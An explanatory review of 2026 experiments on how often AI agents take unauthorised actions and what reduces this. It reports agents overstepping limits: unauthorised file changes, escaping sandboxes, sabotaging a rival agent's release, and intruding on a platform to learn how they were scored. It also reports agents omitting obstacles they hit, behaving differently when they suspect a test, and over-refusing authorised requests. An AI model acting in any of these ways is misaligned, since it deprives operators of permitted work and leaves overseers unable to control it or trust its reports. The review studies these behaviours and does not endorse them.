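Greater competence and longer reasoning made little difference to how often agents took unauthorised actions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents did so in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task. The rate was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. In matched tasks, it was 17.9% when the unauthorised action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary pressures led to unauthorised actions more often than malicious instructions planted in the task did, at 23.5% compared with 17.6%.

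Other tests have found very different rates of unsanctioned actions. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports 840 runs of office tasks in which the rules prohibited one tool. Two GPT-5.6 models never used it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that the UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of a fictional cybersecurity scenario. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

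Differences between models explain some of this variation, but experiments that change one feature of the situation at a time point to four other causes. The best supported is how clear the rule is, followed by whether the prompt draws attention to the forbidden option, what the agent would gain from using it, and whether the agent has a permitted way to report that it is stuck.

### A clear rule

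Users often leave out part of what they mean. Someone might ask a coding agent to clear out old files from several projects without saying to delete only her own. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents 128 requests of this kind. Claude Code made unauthorised changes in 13 tasks, OpenAI's Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24.

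The researchers then stated in each request what the agent could change, for example by naming the owner of the files. None of the three agents made an unauthorised change in the 384 new runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state also rose, from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code still left many tasks unfinished for other reasons.

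An agent that stops exceeding a limit as soon as someone states it probably didn't know the limit or had guessed it wrongly, rather than resisting it. But Yang and colleagues' experiment probably overstates how much a typical operator would gain from stating the rule, because the original requests were deliberately ambiguous and the added statements came from the answer key. An incomplete rule may help much less. Yang and colleagues point to another study that clarified only the terms for the environment, where agents still changed the wrong things in 40–49% of the runs in which they changed anything.

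Anthropic's Siren evaluation also found a large effect. It gives models routine tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, and places something useful for the task outside it (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). Anthropic ran six Claude models through more than 1,700 scenarios without the safeguards in its released products, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026). The prompts never told the models that they could leave the sandbox.

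The four newest models reached outside, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios, but in only 0.6–1.6% did they use what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. At most about one in thirteen of their attempts therefore led to improper use. The rate of improper use was 12.7% for the older Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports that the models reached outside the sandbox 68–96% less often when the system prompt described it and gave six rules about its limits. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less. Some prompts contained text that seemed to allow reaching outside, because it gave the model wide control of the computer it was working on or asked for an exhaustive search and an account of where it had looked. Removing this text lowered the rate by 23–26 percentage points in five of the six models.

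Much of the overreaching in Siren, like much of the resistance to shutdown, therefore seems to have come from uncertainty about what the instructions allowed. But one of the six rules required the model to stop and say so if it needed something it hadn't been given, so the improvement can't all be credited to a clearer limit.

### A visible option

An agent may know that an action is possible without considering whether to take it. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, tested whether drawing attention to such an action makes agents more likely to take it. Two copies of a model shared a simulated system for releasing software. Written instructions assigned each agent its own release, which it had to finish by a deadline, but the system also let it act on the other's. Kanchi counted a crossing whenever an agent changed something that belonged to the other.

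The experiment varied three factors:

- whether an agent's reward depended only on its own result or on how it compared with the other agent's;
- whether the prompt listed the action against the other agent's release among the agent's options;
- whether the prompt stated what that action would achieve.

Three models went through all eight combinations, with 52 runs of each. The table gives the number of runs with a crossing.

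| Action listed? | Reward | Consequence stated? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Own result | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Own result | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Yes | Comparison | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Yes | Comparison | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No model crossed in any of the four combinations in the first row. The agents had the same tools and permissions throughout, so listing the action didn't change what they could do. An agent that weighed every available option would have behaved the same way with and without the list. The result fits an agent that considers only a few of its options, perhaps because planning takes effort, and is more likely to consider those mentioned in the prompt.

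Alternatively, an agent might take an option's appearance on a list as a sign that the option is allowed, so listing it would make the rule less clear. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by listing the option and labeling it as forbidden. If agents still often chose it, the better explanation would be that listing draws their attention to the option.

Listing the action had a sharper effect in this experiment than a clear rule did in Siren, but the evidence is narrower. The main experiment tested three models in one setting, and GLM-5 returned no text in 28–35% of its calls in two of the combinations without the list, so some of its zero counts may reflect a failure to respond. In a smaller test in a second setting, GLM-5 crossed once in ten runs when the action wasn't listed, so listing isn't strictly necessary for a crossing. Crossings there also became more common when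 the prompt listed the action and stated its effect.

### What the agent stands to gain

The same experiment shows how much the payoff matters once an agent has noticed an option. Under the fully competitive version of the reward, an agent earns

R = 50 + (own score − other agent's score) / 2

When an agent's reward depends on how its score compares with another agent's, it earns 0 if it fails its task and scores 0 while the other succeeds and scores 100. If it lowers the other agent's score to 0 as well, it earns 50. When the reward depends only on its own score, it gains nothing by lowering the other's.

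When the action was listed but its consequence was not stated, changing to the competitive reward raised the number of crossings from 0 to 20 for Sonnet 4.5. The increases for GLM-5 and DeepSeek were small enough to be due to chance. When the consequence was also stated, crossings clearly increased in all three models, to as many as 52 of 52. In 88% of crossings in this setting, the agent's reasoning mentioned the reward formula or the agent's own position relative to the other agent.

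Agents were more willing to cross when they had more to gain, as the value of options predicts. But DeepSeek and Sonnet 4.5 sometimes crossed when it earned them nothing, so payoff doesn't explain every case. Crossing also didn't help agents finish their work. The agent that started behind didn't complete its own release in any run, although a simulation showed it could have done so without crossing. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an agent that had found a legitimate way to succeed would still cross.

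An agent can also seek information as its reward. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how their evaluation was scored, rather than stealing answer keys.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never went outside their assignment in 100 runs across Kanchi's two settings, even when doing so would have improved their results. About 88% of their explanations mentioned harm or fairness, and only about 28% mentioned whose work it was. Like Thorstad, who would not rob a bank for money he could use, they seem to have cared about something more than the gain. But an agent that stays within its assignment mainly to avoid harming others might go outside it when doing so looks harmless.

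Payoff ranks below visibility because it made no difference until the prompt listed the action. Pressure to succeed also had little effect in Siren, where removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. But such warnings are a weaker incentive than a reward formula, so Siren doesn't show that payoffs are unimportant.

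### A permitted way to report being stuck

An agent that wants to finish its task has a reason to break a limit if its only other option is to abandon the task. Being able to report the problem gives it a third option. In Siren, a reporting tool reduced the rate of reaching outside by 7–33 percentage points. When Anthropic combined the tool with clear rules and an automatic check on each action, models reached outside in 0–3.7% of scenarios. Improper use fell to zero in five of the six models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

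Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern among agents that could ask questions of a simulated user, who refused any unauthorised proposal. Agents that consulted the user before completing the task did something unauthorised in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. After adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, their odds of doing so were still 40% lower. The researchers didn't control which agents asked, so those that did may have been more cautious to begin with, or their tasks may have made the limit easier to notice.

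An agent also has to recognise that it is stuck and act on it. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), coding agents faced barriers they could not remove. Once they had enough evidence of this, they spent an average of 54.4% of their remaining budget on further tool calls. Four models, which often worked until they ran out of steps, continued for a median of 66–74 steps after that point, while the others continued for 7–21. A long search for another route gives an agent more opportunities to exceed a limit, even if it did not initially intend to.

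Agents can also obey a limit without telling anyone what it prevented. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that these models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. A coding agent that behaved this way might say that the payment fix was complete without adding that it had been unable to release the fix. It would have accepted the restriction, but its operator would wrongly believe that customers could pay again. Instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions, so agents may need instructions to report obstacles as well as a way to report them.

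The reporting option ranks last because it has been tested directly only on one company's models, and its effect varied widely between them. It may also account for part of the improvement from clear rules, since Siren's rules told models to report what they lacked. An experiment that gave agents the rules with and without that instruction would show how much each contributes.

### Refusing what the operator allows

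*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models from the spring of 2026 on 135 pairs of almost identical requests, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should refuse. In some pairs, two users make the same request, but only one has permission for the action. A model passes only if it acts on the authorised request and refuses the other. The requests are paired because a test that counted only unauthorised actions would give a perfect score to an agent that refused everything.

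Without information about permissions or sources, models carried out both requests in 55% of pairs. Nothing in their input distinguished the two requests, so they could pass a pair only by chance, and they passed only 5.8%. When Siu and colleagues told the models who had written each document and which actions the session allowed, the models passed 49%.

The models became much better at refusing unauthorised requests but no better at carrying out authorised ones. They failed on 37–39% of authorised requests on average, however much information they had. Some ran out of turns or met a technical error. The reason they gave most often was that the material was sensitive, such as personnel data. Siu and colleagues calculate that blocking every unauthorised action would raise the pass rate only to 63%, because a block can't make a model carry out an authorised request it has declined.

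A model that refuses sensitive requests regardless of permission is applying a limit of its own rather than following the operator's, though the two overlap. Its refusal of an unauthorised request may therefore be poor evidence that it accepts the operator's restriction. The same model could refuse to send a personnel file to a manager who is entitled to it, yet readily delete somebody else's unimportant files.

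Clear permissions helped agents finish authorised work in Yang and colleagues' experiment but not in Siu and colleagues'. The kind of work is probably one reason. A model has little reason to object to deleting old files once it knows which ones it may delete, but sharing confidential data can seem wrong even with permission. The models in *SudoBench* were also older, so the newest models may refuse fewer authorised requests.

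### Models that suspect a test

All these rates come from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. According to *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026), Anthropic warns that the newer models in Siren may have been more cautious because they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic hasn't fully established why they improved, although training on limits may have contributed. Kanchi has the same concern about Claude Opus 5.5 and therefore treats Sonnet 5.5's refusals as the clearer result. OpenAI's newer models may have the same problem, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation, according to the OpenAI system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

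Tests can also exaggerate how often agents exceed limits, because researchers design many of them to tempt agents. Anthropic says Siren's results are not estimates of how often models reach outside a sandbox in real use. In a separate study, Anthropic advises caution about failure rates from scenarios that researchers found by searching for failures, because the researchers may have adapted a scenario to one model and missed the version that would have led another to fail.

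Differences between conditions in one experiment are more reliable than the rates themselves. If models are equally likely to suspect a test with and without a reporting tool, that suspicion can't explain why they go outside their limits less often when they have the tool. But changing the prompt can also change how much they suspect a test. A list of six rules about a sandbox's limits might make a scenario look more like a test, and models might behave better partly for that reason and partly because the rules are clear. Experimenters could check this by measuring how often models mention a possible test under each version of the prompt, though a model may suspect a test without saying so.
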